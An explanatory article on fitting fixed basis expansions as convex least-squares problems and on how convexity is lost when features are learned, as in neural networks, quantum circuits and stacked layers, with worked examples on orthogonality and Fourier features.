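# Fitting a fixed basis as a convex problem, and what changes when the basis is learned

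## What is a basis expansion, and what does it mean for a fit to be convex?

A basis expansion is a model that computes its output by adding up functions of the input, each multiplied by an adjustable number. Polynomials have this form, and so do the sums of sines and cosines that engineers use to describe sound and vibration. If the functions stay fixed and only the multipliers change, finding the best multipliers is usually a convex problem. Roughly, this means the error is shaped like a bowl, so repeatedly adjusting the multipliers to reduce the error leads to the lowest possible error. A neural network can be written in the same form, but training adjusts its functions as well as its multipliers. This makes the model more flexible, but the problem is generally no longer convex.

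### Data, model and loss

The University of Edinburgh's *Linear regression*, a set of course notes, contains a data set small enough to work through by hand. Three inputs, x = 0.8, 1.9 and 3.1, come with three measured outputs, y = 1.1, 2.3 and 2.9. Suppose someone wants to run a straight line through them. The model is then a formula with two blanks,

f(x) = c1 + c2·x,

and fitting it (or training it, in the language of machine learning) means filling in the blanks well. "Well" needs a definition, and the loss supplies one. A loss is a single number, computed from the data, that grows as the model's outputs move away from the measured ones. The commonest choice is the squared error: subtract f(x) from y at each data point, square the difference, and add up the squares. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, derives this choice from probability. If measurement errors follow a bell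 curve of the same width everywhere, the parameters with the smallest sum of squares are the ones under which the observed data were most probable.

For the three points, the best line is about 0.60 + 0.78x, with a loss of 0.077. It misses the middle point by a visible margin, because the data bend and the line cannot. Adding a term in x² cures that. More generally, one can add up any functions one likes:

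f(x) = c1·φ1(x) + c2·φ2(x) + ... + cp·φp(x).

This is a basis expansion. Each φ is a feature, or basis function, which is a function of the input with no adjustable parameters. The multipliers c1, ..., cp are the coefficients. UMass Amherst's *Basis Expansions* explains that the name comes from how one "expands" the input into a longer list of numbers, which gives the next method more features to use.

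Here are three fits to the same three points. The last uses bell-shaped bumps, exp(−(x − m)²/2), centred at m = 1, 2 and 3.

| Features | Best coefficients | Loss | Output at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, x | 0.60, 0.78 | 0.077 | 3.71 |
| 1, x, x² | −0.16, 1.78, −0.26 | 0 | 2.86 |
| three bumps | 0.67, 0.43, 2.60 | 0 | 1.64 |

Statisticians call fitting any of these three curves "linear regression", even though two of them bend, because "linear" refers to the coefficients. Adding two sets of coefficients adds their curves, and doubling every coefficient doubles the curve's height. This is true of a polynomial and of a sum of sines such as c1·sin(x) + c2·sin(2x) + c3·sin(3x). Hanada gives a deliberately ugly example of a feature, the hyperbolic cosine of the sine of a ratio of two inputs, which is allowed because it contains no parameter. The property is lost when a feature contains an adjustable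 number. In c·sin(ωx), where both c and ω are adjustable, doubling ω squeezes the wave horizontally instead of doubling its height.

### Convex functions

To see what linearity in the coefficients buys, strip the model down to one coefficient, f(x) = c·x, a line through the origin. On the three data points the squared error works out as

L(c) = 13.86c² − 28.48c + 14.91,

a parabola that opens upwards, with its lowest point near c = 1.03. Mark the loss at c = 0, which is 14.91, and at c = 2, which is 13.39, and join the two marks with a straight line. Halfway along, at c = 1, the line stands at 14.15 and the loss at only 0.29. The curve hangs below the chord.

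A function is convex if this happens for every pair of points. In symbols, for any two settings c and c′ of the parameters and any t between 0 and 1,

L((1 − t)·c + t·c′) ≤ (1 − t)·L(c) + t·L(c′).

The left side is the loss at a point between c and c′, and the right side is the height of the chord at that point. The loss can touch the chord but cannot rise above it. c can be a single number or a list of a million numbers.

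Convexity can also be tested by curvature if the function is smooth enough to have second derivatives. Farina (2025), in *The special case of convex functions*, proves that the chord condition holds exactly when such a function never curves downwards, in any direction, at any point. The parabola above passes because its second derivative is 27.72 everywhere. With many coefficients, the test uses a table of second derivatives called the Hessian. The squared error of a fixed-basis fit passes this test whatever the features are.

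### Why local minima are global

Most large models are fitted by gradient descent. One computes the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, moves every parameter a small step against its slope, and repeats until the slopes are almost zero. Hanada compares this to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by repeatedly letting a ball roll a little and then stopping it.

If a function isn't convex, the ball may settle at a local minimum, a point lower than everything nearby but not the lowest overall. Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel give the example x³ − 3x in *Convex Optimization*. This function fails the curvature test because it bends downwards wherever x is negative. A ball that starts at x = 2 and moves downhill in small steps settles at x = 1, where the function equals −2 and rises on both sides. But the function equals −18 at x = −3 and falls without limit further left, so it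 has no global minimum.

With a convex loss this cannot happen, and the proof takes only a few lines. Suppose c is a local minimum, and suppose that somewhere else, perhaps very far away, there is a point c′ with a lower loss. Walk from c towards c′ in a straight line. After a fraction t of the journey, the chord condition puts the loss at no more than

(1 − t)·L(c) + t·L(c′),

and since L(c′) is smaller than L(c), this is smaller than L(c) for every t above zero, however tiny. So there are points as close to c as one likes with a lower loss than c. That contradicts the assumption that c was a local minimum. Hence no lower point exists anywhere, and c is a global minimum.

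Farina also proves a companion result, that any point where a smooth convex function has zero gradient is a global minimum. This result matters more for gradient descent, which stops where the gradient is zero, and for functions in general such a point need not be a minimum. A smooth convex function lies on or above each of its tangents, and the tangent is level where the gradient is zero, so the function is nowhere lower than it is at that point. Gradient descent therefore can't get permanently stuck at a saddle point or at a local minimum that isn't global.

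### The limits of the guarantee

The theorem doesn't guarantee exactly one best answer. Suppose we fit the three data points with four features, 1, x, x² and x³. The quadratic in the table already has zero loss, and so does that quadratic plus any multiple of (x − 0.8)(x − 1.9)(x − 3.1), because this product is zero at all three inputs. Infinitely many sets of coefficients are therefore tied. Boyd and colleagues note that the optimal points of a convex problem always form a convex set, so the tied solutions make up one connected region. Strict convexity, in which the function lies strictly below every chord between the chord's two ends, rules out ties. If two minima were tied, a point between them would be lower than both, which is a contradiction. A convex function can also have no minimum. For example, e^x approaches zero as x decreases but never reaches it.

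Convexity also does not guarantee that a problem can be solved quickly. Boyd and colleagues teach that convex problems are easy and non-convex ones hard, which is a good rule for the problems people meet in practice but not a theorem. *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations* shows how to rewrite a very broad class of problems, many of them intractable, in convex form. To find the maximum of a function, one looks for the smallest number γ such that γ minus the function is never negative. This new problem is convex but exactly as hard as the original, because the difficulty now lies in checking whether a given γ meets the condition. Copositive programs, a well-studied case, optimise over matrices M for which xᵀMx is never negative when all the entries of x are non-negative. These matrices form a convex set, yet *Computational complexity of sum-of-squares bounds for copositive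 programs* (2025) points out that such programs can encode classical NP-hard problems, such as finding the largest group of nodes in a network with no two directly linked. No known algorithm for these problems has a running time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

Least squares over a fixed basis is not nearly as bad, but it still has practical limits. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Neural networks introduction*, the standard direct method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of coefficients and memory proportional to the square, and 100,000 coefficients are too many for such methods on a laptop. Beyond that size, people use step-by-step methods such as gradient descent.

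A global minimum of the loss does not guarantee good predictions either. In the table, the quadratic and the bumps both pass exactly through the three data points, so each is the best possible fit with its features, but at x = 4 one gives 2.86 and the other 1.64. The three points are not enough to determine which is closer to the truth. The University of Toronto's *Nonlinear Regression* gives an example where the truth is known. It samples a sine curve, adds random noise, and fits a sum of bumps by least squares. The fitted curve passes through every noisy point but is a poor copy of the sine. This is overfitting, and even a perfect optimiser does not prevent it, because the overfitted curve is the one that minimises the loss. The usual remedy is to add a penalty on large coefficients to the loss. This keeps the problem quadratic, but in the same example too strong a penalty also flattened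 the curve.

### The same sum with adjustable features

So far somebody has had to choose the features, including details such as where the bumps sit and how wide they are. A two-layer neural network hands part of that choice to the fit. Its formula is

f(x) = a1·σ(w1·x + b1) + a2·σ(w2·x + b2) + ... + am·σ(wm·x + bm).

The function σ is the activation function, a simple bent curve that stays the same throughout. Common choices are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which climbs in an S-shape from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, max(0, t), which is flat and then rises in a straight line. Each term σ(wj·x + bj) is a feature, and the multipliers a1, ..., am are the coefficients, or output weights. The numbers w and b inside the features are new, and are called the hidden weights. With a single input and a sigmoid, w sets how steep the step is and b sets where it happens. With several inputs, wj is a list of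 numbers, one for each input, and also sets the direction in which the feature varies.

Choosing the hidden weights by hand and fitting only the coefficients gives an ordinary basis expansion. According to the Edinburgh notes, students who have done this have already used a neural network but left part of it unfitted. Some authors call this a three-layer or single-hidden-layer network, but Christopher Bishop's textbook chapter *Neural Networks* recommends "two-layer" because the network has two layers of adjustable weights. Deeper networks build features from other features, but the standard ones still end with a weighted sum, so the last layer is still a basis expansion in the features that the earlier layers compute.

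A few adjustable features can fit very different functions. Bishop's chapter shows a network with three of them, each an S-shaped curve, trained separately on 50 points from each of four functions: a parabola, a sine, the absolute value of x, and a step. The same formula fits all four because training places the three features differently each time. Three fixed features would fit a function this well only by luck or if they were chosen with the function already known. Using more fixed features takes little computation with a single input, but the computation grows quickly with the number of inputs. A general polynomial of degree four in 100 inputs has 4,598,126 coefficients.

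Learning the basis means losing the guarantee of reaching the minimum loss. Once the hidden weights can be adjusted, the model is no longer linear in everything the fit changes, and the loss is in general not convex. Training the same network from different starting points may therefore give different losses, whereas good software reaches the same minimum loss each time it fits the same fixed basis. Boyd and colleagues list neural network training among the uses of local optimisation methods, which they say "provide no information about how suboptimal the point found is". If training stops at a loss of 0.3, you can't tell from the method whether 0.1 was attainable. A learned basis can provide better features, but whether that justifies losing the guarantee depends on how much the features matter and how badly the search goes wrong in practice.

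A basis can also be partly learned. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (2026) studies two-layer networks in which a fraction P of the hidden units can train while the others keep random hidden weights. At P = 0 the fit is linear least squares, and with any trainable hidden units it is generally non-convex. *Half-Layered Neural Networks* (Alpaydin, 2025) instead fixes each feature's direction at random and trains only a scale and a shift inside each feature. This loss is also non-convex. Alpaydin believes it is easier to minimise because it has far fewer parameters, but does not prove this.

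## Under what conditions is fitting a fixed basis convex?

Least squares over a fixed basis is convex whatever the features are. For other kinds of fit, the loss must also be a convex function of the model's output, and the fit must adjust the coefficients directly, over a convex set. Without these conditions, a model with fixed features can have spurious local minima and saddle points, as a neural network can.

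"Fixed" means only that the fit does not change the features. The University of Toronto notes suggest centring bumps on the data points or on clusters of them. Both choices use the data, but the basis is still fixed because the centres are set before the fit begins.

### The least-squares case

Put the features' values at the data points into a table Φ, with one row per data point and one column per feature. Statisticians call this the design matrix. For a straight line through the three points from the Edinburgh notes, the features are 1 and x, and the rows of Φ are (1, 0.8), (1, 1.9) and (1, 3.1). Multiplying Φ by the list of coefficients c gives the model's output at every data point, so the mean squared error is

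L(c) = (1/n)‖y − Φc‖².

Here n is the number of data points, and ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries of a list. Dividing by n changes the height of the bowl but not the position of its lowest point. Multiplied out, the loss is

L(c) = (1/n)(cᵀΦᵀΦc − 2cᵀΦᵀy + yᵀy),

where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. This is quadratic in c, so its second derivatives are constants, and the Hessian is (2/n)ΦᵀΦ. The curvature along any direction v is then

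(2/n)vᵀΦᵀΦv = (2/n)‖Φv‖².

A sum of squares is never negative, so the loss never curves downwards and is convex. This holds for any features, even if they overlap, repeat one another or are far from orthogonal. The Hessian doesn't depend on the measured outputs y either, so noise in y shifts the loss surface without changing its shape.

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which gives the normal equations:

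ΦᵀΦc = Φᵀy.

For the straight line, these equations are 3c1 + 5.8c2 = 6.3 and 5.8c1 + 13.86c2 = 14.24, and their solution is c1 = 0.60 and c2 = 0.78. The equations can also be written Φᵀ(y − Φc) = 0, which means that the fit's errors have zero inner product with every feature. The line's errors are −0.118, 0.226 and −0.108. Apart from rounding, they sum to zero, and so do their products with the corresponding x values. Rowan (2025), in *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method*, calls this condition by its engineering name, Galerkin optimality.

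Geometry explains why the normal equations always have a solution. Treat the n measured outputs as a single point y in n-dimensional space. The outputs the model can produce form a flat sheet through the origin, which always contains a point closest to y. Least squares therefore always attains its minimum, unlike some convex functions.

### When only one set of coefficients is best

The minimiser is unique exactly when the columns of Φ are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The curvature along v is zero only if Φv = 0, that is, if the curve with coefficients v passes through zero at every data point. If the columns are independent, only v = 0 satisfies this, so the loss curves upwards in every direction and has exactly one minimiser. If some nonzero v also satisfies it, adding any multiple of v to a minimiser changes neither the outputs at the data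 points nor the loss, so the minimiser is not unique.

Only the features' values at the data points matter. For example, x and x³ are different functions, but they agree at −1, 0 and 1, so their columns are identical if those are the only inputs.

Suppose we include the feature x twice when fitting a line through the origin, so that f(x) = c1·x + c2·x. The loss on the three data points then depends only on c1 + c2, and it is lowest when this sum is 1.027. Plotted over c1 and c2, the loss has a straight valley with a level floor. Every point on the floor gives the same fitted line, so the predictions are unaffected, but the individual coefficients can't be interpreted. For example, the pairs (1.027, 0) and (1000, −998.973) fit equally well.

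A valley also appears when there are more features than data points, because a table with n rows cannot have more than n independent columns. This valley matters more because different points on its floor can give different curves. In the cubic fit with infinitely many tied solutions, adding (x − 0.8)(x − 1.9)(x − 3.1) to the quadratic raises the output at x = 4 from 2.86 to 8.91. Gradient descent with small enough steps ends at the point on the floor nearest to where it started, because the gradient has no component along the floor. The fitted curve's prediction at x = 4 therefore depends on the starting coefficients.

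When the columns are nearly linearly dependent, the minimiser is still unique, but the objective has a large condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature). This makes the fit slow and sensitive to noise.

A ridge penalty removes the ties. It adds λ‖c‖² to the loss, where λ is a positive number chosen in advance, and this adds 2λ to the curvature in every direction. Even along a valley floor the loss now curves upwards, so there is exactly one minimiser for any features and any data. It solves

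(ΦᵀΦ + nλI)c = Φᵀy,

where I is the table with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The University of Toronto notes derive the same formula for a loss without the 1/n, so theirs has λ in place of nλ.

The ridge solution divides the coefficient equally between the two copies of the duplicated feature. With the four polynomial features and λ close to zero, the solution is close to 0.44 + 0.51x + 0.49x² − 0.13x³, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients of all the curves through the three points. This curve gives 2.09 at x = 4. The data give no reason to prefer 2.09 to 2.86 or 8.91, so the penalty alone determines the choice. The choice also depends on the units of x, because changing the units changes which coefficients are small.

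### Other losses, penalties and constraints

The same guarantee holds for many losses besides squared error. Let z be the model's output at one data point, and suppose z is affine in the coefficients, meaning a weighted sum of them plus perhaps a constant. Suppose also that the loss ℓ(z) is convex in z. Take two settings c and c′, with outputs z and z′. A fraction t of the way from c to c′, the output is exactly (1 − t)z + tz′, because z is affine. Since ℓ is convex,

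ℓ((1 − t)z + tz′) ≤ (1 − t)ℓ(z) + tℓ(z′).

This inequality is the chord condition for the loss at each data point as a function of the coefficients. Summing it over the data points proves that the total loss is also convex, and adding a convex penalty keeps the objective convex.

Four common losses meet the condition. In the last two, the label y is +1 or −1, and the sign of z is the predicted label.

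| Loss | Value at one data point | Why it is convex in z |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | (y − z)² | Its curvature is 2 everywhere |
| Absolute | max(y − z, z − y) | It is the larger of two straight lines |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − yz) | It is the larger of two straight lines |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−yz)) | Its curvature is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is positive |

Absolute loss is less sensitive to outliers than squared error. If the model is a single constant, squared error gives the mean of the three measurements, 2.1, and absolute loss gives the median, 2.3. If someone mistypes 2.9 as 29, the mean rises to 10.8 and the median stays at 2.3. But absolute loss can have several equally good fits even when the columns are independent. For the two measurements 1 and 3, every constant between 1 and 3 has a total absolute loss of 2, which is the minimum.

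Minimising absolute loss is a linear program, a problem in which both the objective and the constraints are linear. The program has an extra variable for each data point, constrained to be at least y − z and at least z − y, and minimises the sum of these variables. In November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs, one whose number of arithmetic steps does not grow with the number of digits in the data. This settled what Huiberts calls one of the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

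Logistic loss can fail to have a minimum. With one data point labelled +1 and one feature equal to 1, the loss at coefficient c is ln(1 + e^(−c)), which keeps falling as c grows. The same happens whenever some choice of coefficients puts every point strictly on the correct side of the decision boundary, because doubling those coefficients lowers the loss. Adding a ridge penalty guarantees a minimum in this case too.

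The lasso penalty, λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, is also convex, and it sets some coefficients to exactly zero. For a single coefficient c, the expression (c − a)² + λ|c| is smallest at c = 0 if a lies between −λ/2 and λ/2. Otherwise, the minimum is at the value of a shifted towards zero by λ/2. Unlike ridge, the lasso does not always remove ties. If a feature appears twice, splitting a positive coefficient between the copies in any non-negative proportions leaves the sum of absolute values unchanged.

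With constraints, every local minimum is still global as long as the allowed coefficients form a convex set. The proof uses the straight line from one setting of the coefficients to a better one, so every point on that line must be allowed. Requiring the coefficients to be non-negative gives a convex set, as does requiring them to sum to one. Constraints on the curve itself often do too. For example, the curve's height at x = 4 is a weighted sum of the coefficients, so requiring it to be at most 3 is a linear constraint. Requiring the squares of the coefficients to sum to exactly one does not give a convex set, because the allowed coefficients then form a sphere, and the line segment between two points on a sphere passes through its interior.

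These conditions are sufficient for convexity but not necessary. When they don't hold, convexity can depend on the data. Suppose the output is c², which is not affine in c. With a target of 0, the squared error is c⁴, which is convex. With a target of 1, it is (c² − 1)², which is not convex because it has minima at −1 and 1 and is higher between them.

### Squared error through a sigmoid

People often pass the weighted sum through a sigmoid to turn it into a probability between 0 and 1. Applying squared error to that probability breaks the rule, because the probability is not affine in the coefficients. With one data point, one feature equal to 1 and a target of 0, the loss is σ(c)². Its second derivative is

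2σ(c)²(1 − σ(c))(2 − 3σ(c)),

which is negative once σ(c) exceeds 2/3, that is, once c exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. Beyond that point the loss bends over and levels off towards 1. At c = 10 the model is almost certain of the wrong answer, yet the slope is only about 0.00009, so gradient descent hardly moves.

With a sigmoid output, the squared error on two data points can have a spurious local minimum. Suppose the model predicts σ(cx), and the targets are 0.1 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 10. The total squared error has a global minimum of 0.22 near c = 0.21 and a local minimum of 1.00 near c = −2.2. Gradient descent that starts at c = −1 with small steps converges to the worse minimum.

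Log loss avoids this without changing the model or the features. It is −ln(σ(c)) when the target is 1, −ln(1 − σ(c)) when the target is 0, and the corresponding weighted average of the two for a target in between. For a target of 0, the loss becomes ln(1 + e^c), the logistic loss for the label −1. Its slope at c = 10 is almost 1, so a confident mistake produces a strong correction.

### Counting mistakes

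For a classifier, the most natural loss is often the number of mistakes, called the zero-one loss. For one point labelled +1 with feature 1, the loss is 1 when the coefficient c is negative and 0 when c is positive. This loss is not convex, because at c = −0.5 it is 1, while the chord from c = −1 to c = 3 has height 0.875 there. Gradient descent does not help, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist. Finding the linear rule with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general.

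Practitioners therefore minimise hinge or logistic loss instead. Hinge loss is at least 1 for every mistake, so a small total guarantees few mistakes. But when no setting makes the total small, the setting at the global minimum of the hinge loss can make many more mistakes than another setting would. Take ten points at x = 1 labelled +1 and one point at x = 100 labelled −1, with the model f(x) = c·x. Any positive c makes one mistake. The lowest hinge loss is 10.1, at c = −0.01, which gets all ten points at x = 1 wrong.

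Capping the squared error causes a similar problem. A cap limits the influence of outliers by assigning the same loss to all large errors. Suppose one fits a constant c to the measurements 0, 0 and 10, and the loss for each error is its square or 1, whichever is smaller. The total loss has its global minimum of 1 at c = 0. At c = 10 it is 2 and rises on both sides, so there is a spurious local minimum even though the model's only feature is fixed. A search that starts near 10 stays there.

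### Choosing the best k features

A scientist may want a formula with only a few terms, say the best ten features out of a hundred. This is least squares with at most k nonzero coefficients. The set of allowed coefficients is not convex. With k = 1, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but the point halfway between them, (0.5, 0.5), is not, because it uses two features.

Suppose the loss is (c1 − 3)² + (c2 − 1)² and k is 1. The best fit using only the first feature is (3, 0), with a loss of 1, and the best fit using only the second is (0, 1), with a loss of 9. The second solution is a local minimum because a small change to c2 raises the loss, and any change to c1 would add a second feature, exceeding the limit k.

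Once the features are chosen, fitting the coefficients is a convex problem. The difficulty is the number of possible choices, since there are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten features from a hundred. Finding the best subset is NP-hard in general.

The lasso is a common convex substitute. In the two-feature example, λ = 2 gives the coefficients (2, 0). The lasso keeps the right feature but shrinks its coefficient from 3 to 2, and refitting that feature alone by least squares restores the 3. When features are strongly correlated, the lasso can keep the wrong ones, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best subset.

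### Coefficients that depend on other parameters

In some models the features are fixed but nobody can set the coefficients directly. Rowan gives a small example. The model's output is the pair (cos θ, sin θ), and the target is (2, 2). The pair is a weighted sum of the fixed vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), so fitting the two weights directly would be convex. But the only adjustable parameter is the angle θ, and the squared error is

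(cos θ − 2)² + (sin θ − 2)² = 9 − 4(cos θ + sin θ).

The slope of the loss is zero at the point of the unit circle nearest the target (θ = π/4, loss 3.34) and at the point farthest from it (θ = 5π/4, loss 14.66). A zero gradient guarantees the best possible fit when the coefficients are free, but when they are confined to the unit circle, it can also occur at the worst fit.

The choice of algorithm therefore matters more. Newton's method approximates the loss by a quadratic and jumps to the point where the quadratic's gradient is zero. On a least-squares problem with independent columns, it reaches the minimum in one step. Rowan also used it to find the point nearest the centre of a doughnut-shaped surface formed by the outputs of a model with two angles. This loss has two minima, two maxima and four saddle points, and from random starting points Newton's method did not converge preferentially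 to the minima.

Variational quantum circuits have the same structure. Such a circuit is a program for a quantum computer that rotates the states of qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. Some rotation angles depend on the input x, and training adjusts the others, written θ. The prediction is the average of many measurements. Schuld, Sweke and Meyer (2020), in *The effect of data encoding on the expressive power of variational quantum machine learning*, proved that this average is a sum of sines and cosines of x:

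f(x) = Σ cω(θ)·e^(iωx).

The frequencies ω depend only on the gates that take in x, while the coefficients cω depend on the whole circuit, including θ. When Schuld and colleagues trained a one-qubit circuit that takes in x once, it could fit a wave of the matching frequency. Because training could not change the basis, the circuit failed when they rescaled the inputs so that the frequencies no longer matched, and also when the target had two frequencies.

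The simplest circuit of this kind rotates a qubit by θ and then by x about the same axis. Its output is

cos(x + θ) = cos θ·cos x − sin θ·sin x.

The features cos x and sin x are fixed, and the coefficients lie on a unit circle. If the target is 2cos x − 2sin x, measured at evenly spaced inputs over a full cycle, the mean squared error is half the loss in Rowan's example. In general, when the trained parameters are rotation angles, the circuit and its loss repeat after enough full turns of any one angle. A periodic convex function must be constant, so the loss cannot be convex in an angle unless that angle has no effect on it.

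Fitting the coefficients of cos x and sin x by ordinary least squares would be convex, but it would give 2 and −2, which this circuit cannot produce. A more flexible circuit might produce them, but we would still have to find the right angles.

### Stacked layers with a fixed basis

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network has a learned one-variable curve on each connection. Each curve is a weighted sum of fixed functions, usually splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. The output of a one-layer network is therefore a basis expansion in the original inputs, so fitting the weights by least squares is convex. Adding a second layer generally makes the problem nonconvex, because the inputs to that layer's functions depend on the first layer's weights.

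Convexity can fail with two layers, even if each layer has just one feature, its own input. The first layer computes h = a·x and the second computes f = c·h, so f(x) = c·a·x. For a single data point with x = 1 and y = 1, the loss is (ca − 1)². The loss is zero at a = c = 1 and at a = c = −1, but it is 1 halfway between them, at a = c = 0, so the loss is not convex. The gradient is also zero at this midpoint, but the point is a saddle, because the loss falls if a and c move slightly away from zero with the same sign and rises if they take opposite signs.

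In this example the loss is convex in a alone and in c alone, so one can alternate between fitting a with c fixed and fitting c with a fixed. No step raises the loss, but the procedure can stop at the saddle. If the second layer's feature is h² instead, the output is c·(ax)², and even fitting a alone is not convex. With c = 1, for example, the loss is (a² − 1)², which has a local maximum at a = 0. Each layer's features are fixed functions of that layer's input, but the second layer's features, as functions of x, change whenever a does, like the features of a neural network whose hidden weights are being trained.

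## What does orthogonality add, and why are Fourier expansions the standard case?

Many people first meet basis expansions as Fourier series, which are sums of sines and cosines with whole-number frequencies. These features are orthogonal, which makes the least-squares fit easier to solve because it splits one problem with p coefficients into p separate problems with one coefficient each. The fit would be convex even without orthogonality, since least squares is convex for any fixed features, even identical ones.

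Two features are orthogonal on a set of data points if the products of their values at those points sum to zero. Each such sum is an entry of the Gram matrix ΦᵀΦ, so with orthogonal features every entry off the diagonal is zero. The normal equations ΦᵀΦc = Φᵀy then no longer link the coefficients to one another, and each coefficient has its own formula:

cj = Σ φj(xi)·yi / Σ φj(xi)².

The numerator is the inner product of the feature with the data, and the denominator is the feature's squared length.

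### Four points on a circle

Suppose the inputs are 0, π/2, π and 3π/2, the features are 1, cos x and sin x, and the measured outputs are 3, 1, 1 and −1.

| x | 1 | cos x | sin x | y | Fit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| π/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| π | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3π/2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The three feature columns are orthogonal, with squared lengths 4, 2 and 2, so the Gram matrix is diagonal with these entries. Their inner products with the data are also 4, 2 and 2, so every coefficient is 1 and the fit is 1 + cos x + sin x.

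The errors 1, −1, 1 and −1 are the values of cos 2x at the four points. If we add cos 2x as a fourth feature, its column is orthogonal to the other three and its coefficient is 4/4 = 1. The loss falls to zero and the first three coefficients stay at 1. Without orthogonality, a new feature usually changes the old coefficients. When we added x² to the straight line fitted to the three Edinburgh points, the coefficient of x rose from 0.78 to 1.78.

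The squared outputs sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12. By Parseval's identity, this equals the sum over the four terms of each squared coefficient times its squared length, which is 4 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 12. Leaving out cos 2x therefore leaves a squared error of 4. More generally, if the features are orthogonal and each has a mean square of 1, the mean squared error of the best truncated expansion is the sum of the squares of the omitted coefficients (Adcock, 2024, *Optimal sampling for least-squares approximation*).

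Parseval's identity also makes it easy to choose the best k features, a problem that is NP-hard in general. If the features are orthogonal on the n data points and have equal length, the best k are those with the largest coefficients in absolute value. The identity shows when including a feature improves the fit, too. Suppose the features have mean square 1 and each measurement contains independent noise with variance σ². Including a feature removes its squared true coefficient from the expected error but adds σ²/n, because the fit estimates the coefficient from noisy data. A feature therefore makes the fit worse on average if its true coefficient is smaller than σ/√n in absolute value.

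### The same fit with one point missing

Now delete the last measurement and keep the features 1, cos x and sin x. The problem is still convex, but the constant and the sine are no longer orthogonal, because the sine column is now (0, 1, 0), which has inner product 1 with the column of ones. The Gram matrix becomes

| | 1 | cos x | sin x |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **cos x** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
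| **sin x** | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best coefficients are now 2, 1 and −1, and the fit passes through all three points. The separate formula for each coefficient would give 5/3, 1 and 1, with a squared error of 3.

The condition number rises from 4/2 = 2 to (2 + √2)/(2 − √2), or about 5.8, which slows gradient descent. With the best fixed step size, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by at most 1/3 in the four-point problem and by at most 0.71 in the three-point problem. Reducing the distance a thousandfold can take 7 steps with four points and 20 with three. The fit also becomes more sensitive to noise. The variance of the sine coefficient triples, from σ²/2 to 3σ²/2.

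Orthogonality can be restored by changing the features. The sine column has mean 1/3, so we replace sin x by sin x − 1/3, whose column (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) is orthogonal to both of the others. The separate formulas now give the coefficients 5/3, 1 and −1, and

5/3 + cos x − (sin x − 1/3) = 2 + cos x − sin x,

which is the same curve as before. Subtracting from each feature its overlap with the earlier ones is called the Gram–Schmidt process, and it works for any linearly independent columns.

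### Why monomials are a poor basis

The monomials 1, x, x², x³, … are far from orthogonal. On the interval from 0 to 1, x⁹ and x¹⁰ have almost the same shape, staying near zero and then rising steeply to 1. If we scale both to unit length, their inner product is 0.9987, where 1 would mean they were identical. The data can then determine the sum of their coefficients well but the difference poorly.

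With inputs spread evenly over this interval, the condition number of the Gram matrix is about 524 for three monomials, 480,000 for five and 1.6 × 10¹³ for ten. Each extra monomial multiplies the condition number by roughly thirty. Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so solving the normal equations with ten monomials can leave only about three correct digits in the coefficients. Methods that work directly on the design matrix Φ lose about half as many digits, because its condition number is the square root of the Gram matrix's. In *Tensor Network Based Feature Learning Model*, Saiapin and Batselier (2025) chose Fourier features over polynomial ones because of this instability.

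The usual remedy is orthogonal polynomials. On the interval from −1 to 1, the Gram–Schmidt process turns 1, x and x² into 1, x and x² − 1/3, the first three Legendre polynomials up to scaling. They can represent the same curves as the monomials, and Cohen, Davenport and Leviatan (2011) note in *On the stability and accuracy of least squares approximations* that the least-squares fit does not depend on the basis used to compute it. An orthogonal basis makes the arithmetic more accurate and gradient descent faster without changing the exact minimiser. The fitted curve does depend on the basis if there is a ridge penalty or if gradient descent stops early, because the effects of both depend on the coefficients themselves.

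### Orthogonal under a measure, orthogonal on the data

Textbooks that call sines and cosines orthogonal usually mean orthogonal under a measure, which is a rule for weighting the inputs. The inner product of two functions is then the average of their product over all inputs, not just the data points. Sines and cosines are orthogonal under the uniform measure on a circle, and Legendre polynomials are orthogonal under the uniform measure on the interval from −1 to 1. But a fit uses only the data points, and features that are orthogonal under the measure can fail to be orthogonal on the data, as the three-point example shows.

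Equally spaced points avoid this problem for Fourier features. The constant and the sines and cosines up to frequency d make 2d + 1 features, and Cohen and colleagues show that these are exactly orthogonal on n equally spaced points as long as 2d + 1 ≤ n. This holds because the product of two features is a sum of waves with frequencies up to 2d, and a wave with any frequency from 1 to n − 1 sums to zero over the n points.

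Beyond this limit, different waves can agree at every data point, which engineers call aliasing. On our four points, cos 3x takes the values 1, 0, −1 and 0, the same as cos x, so no fit to these measurements can distinguish the two. The function sin 2x is zero at all four points.

Equal spacing also makes the computation fast. Calculating n coefficients as separate inner products takes about n² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform takes about n·log₂ n, so a million points need about 20 million multiplications instead of a trillion. It saves work by reusing sums that several coefficients share. In the four-point example, it first pairs opposite points. The outputs at 0 and π are 3 and 1, with sum 4 and difference 2. The outputs at π/2 and 3π/2 are 1 and −1, with sum 0 and difference 2. The two differences are the inner products with cos x and sin x. Adding the two sums gives 4, the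 inner product with the constant, and subtracting the second from the first also gives 4, the inner product with cos 2x.

### How many random points are enough

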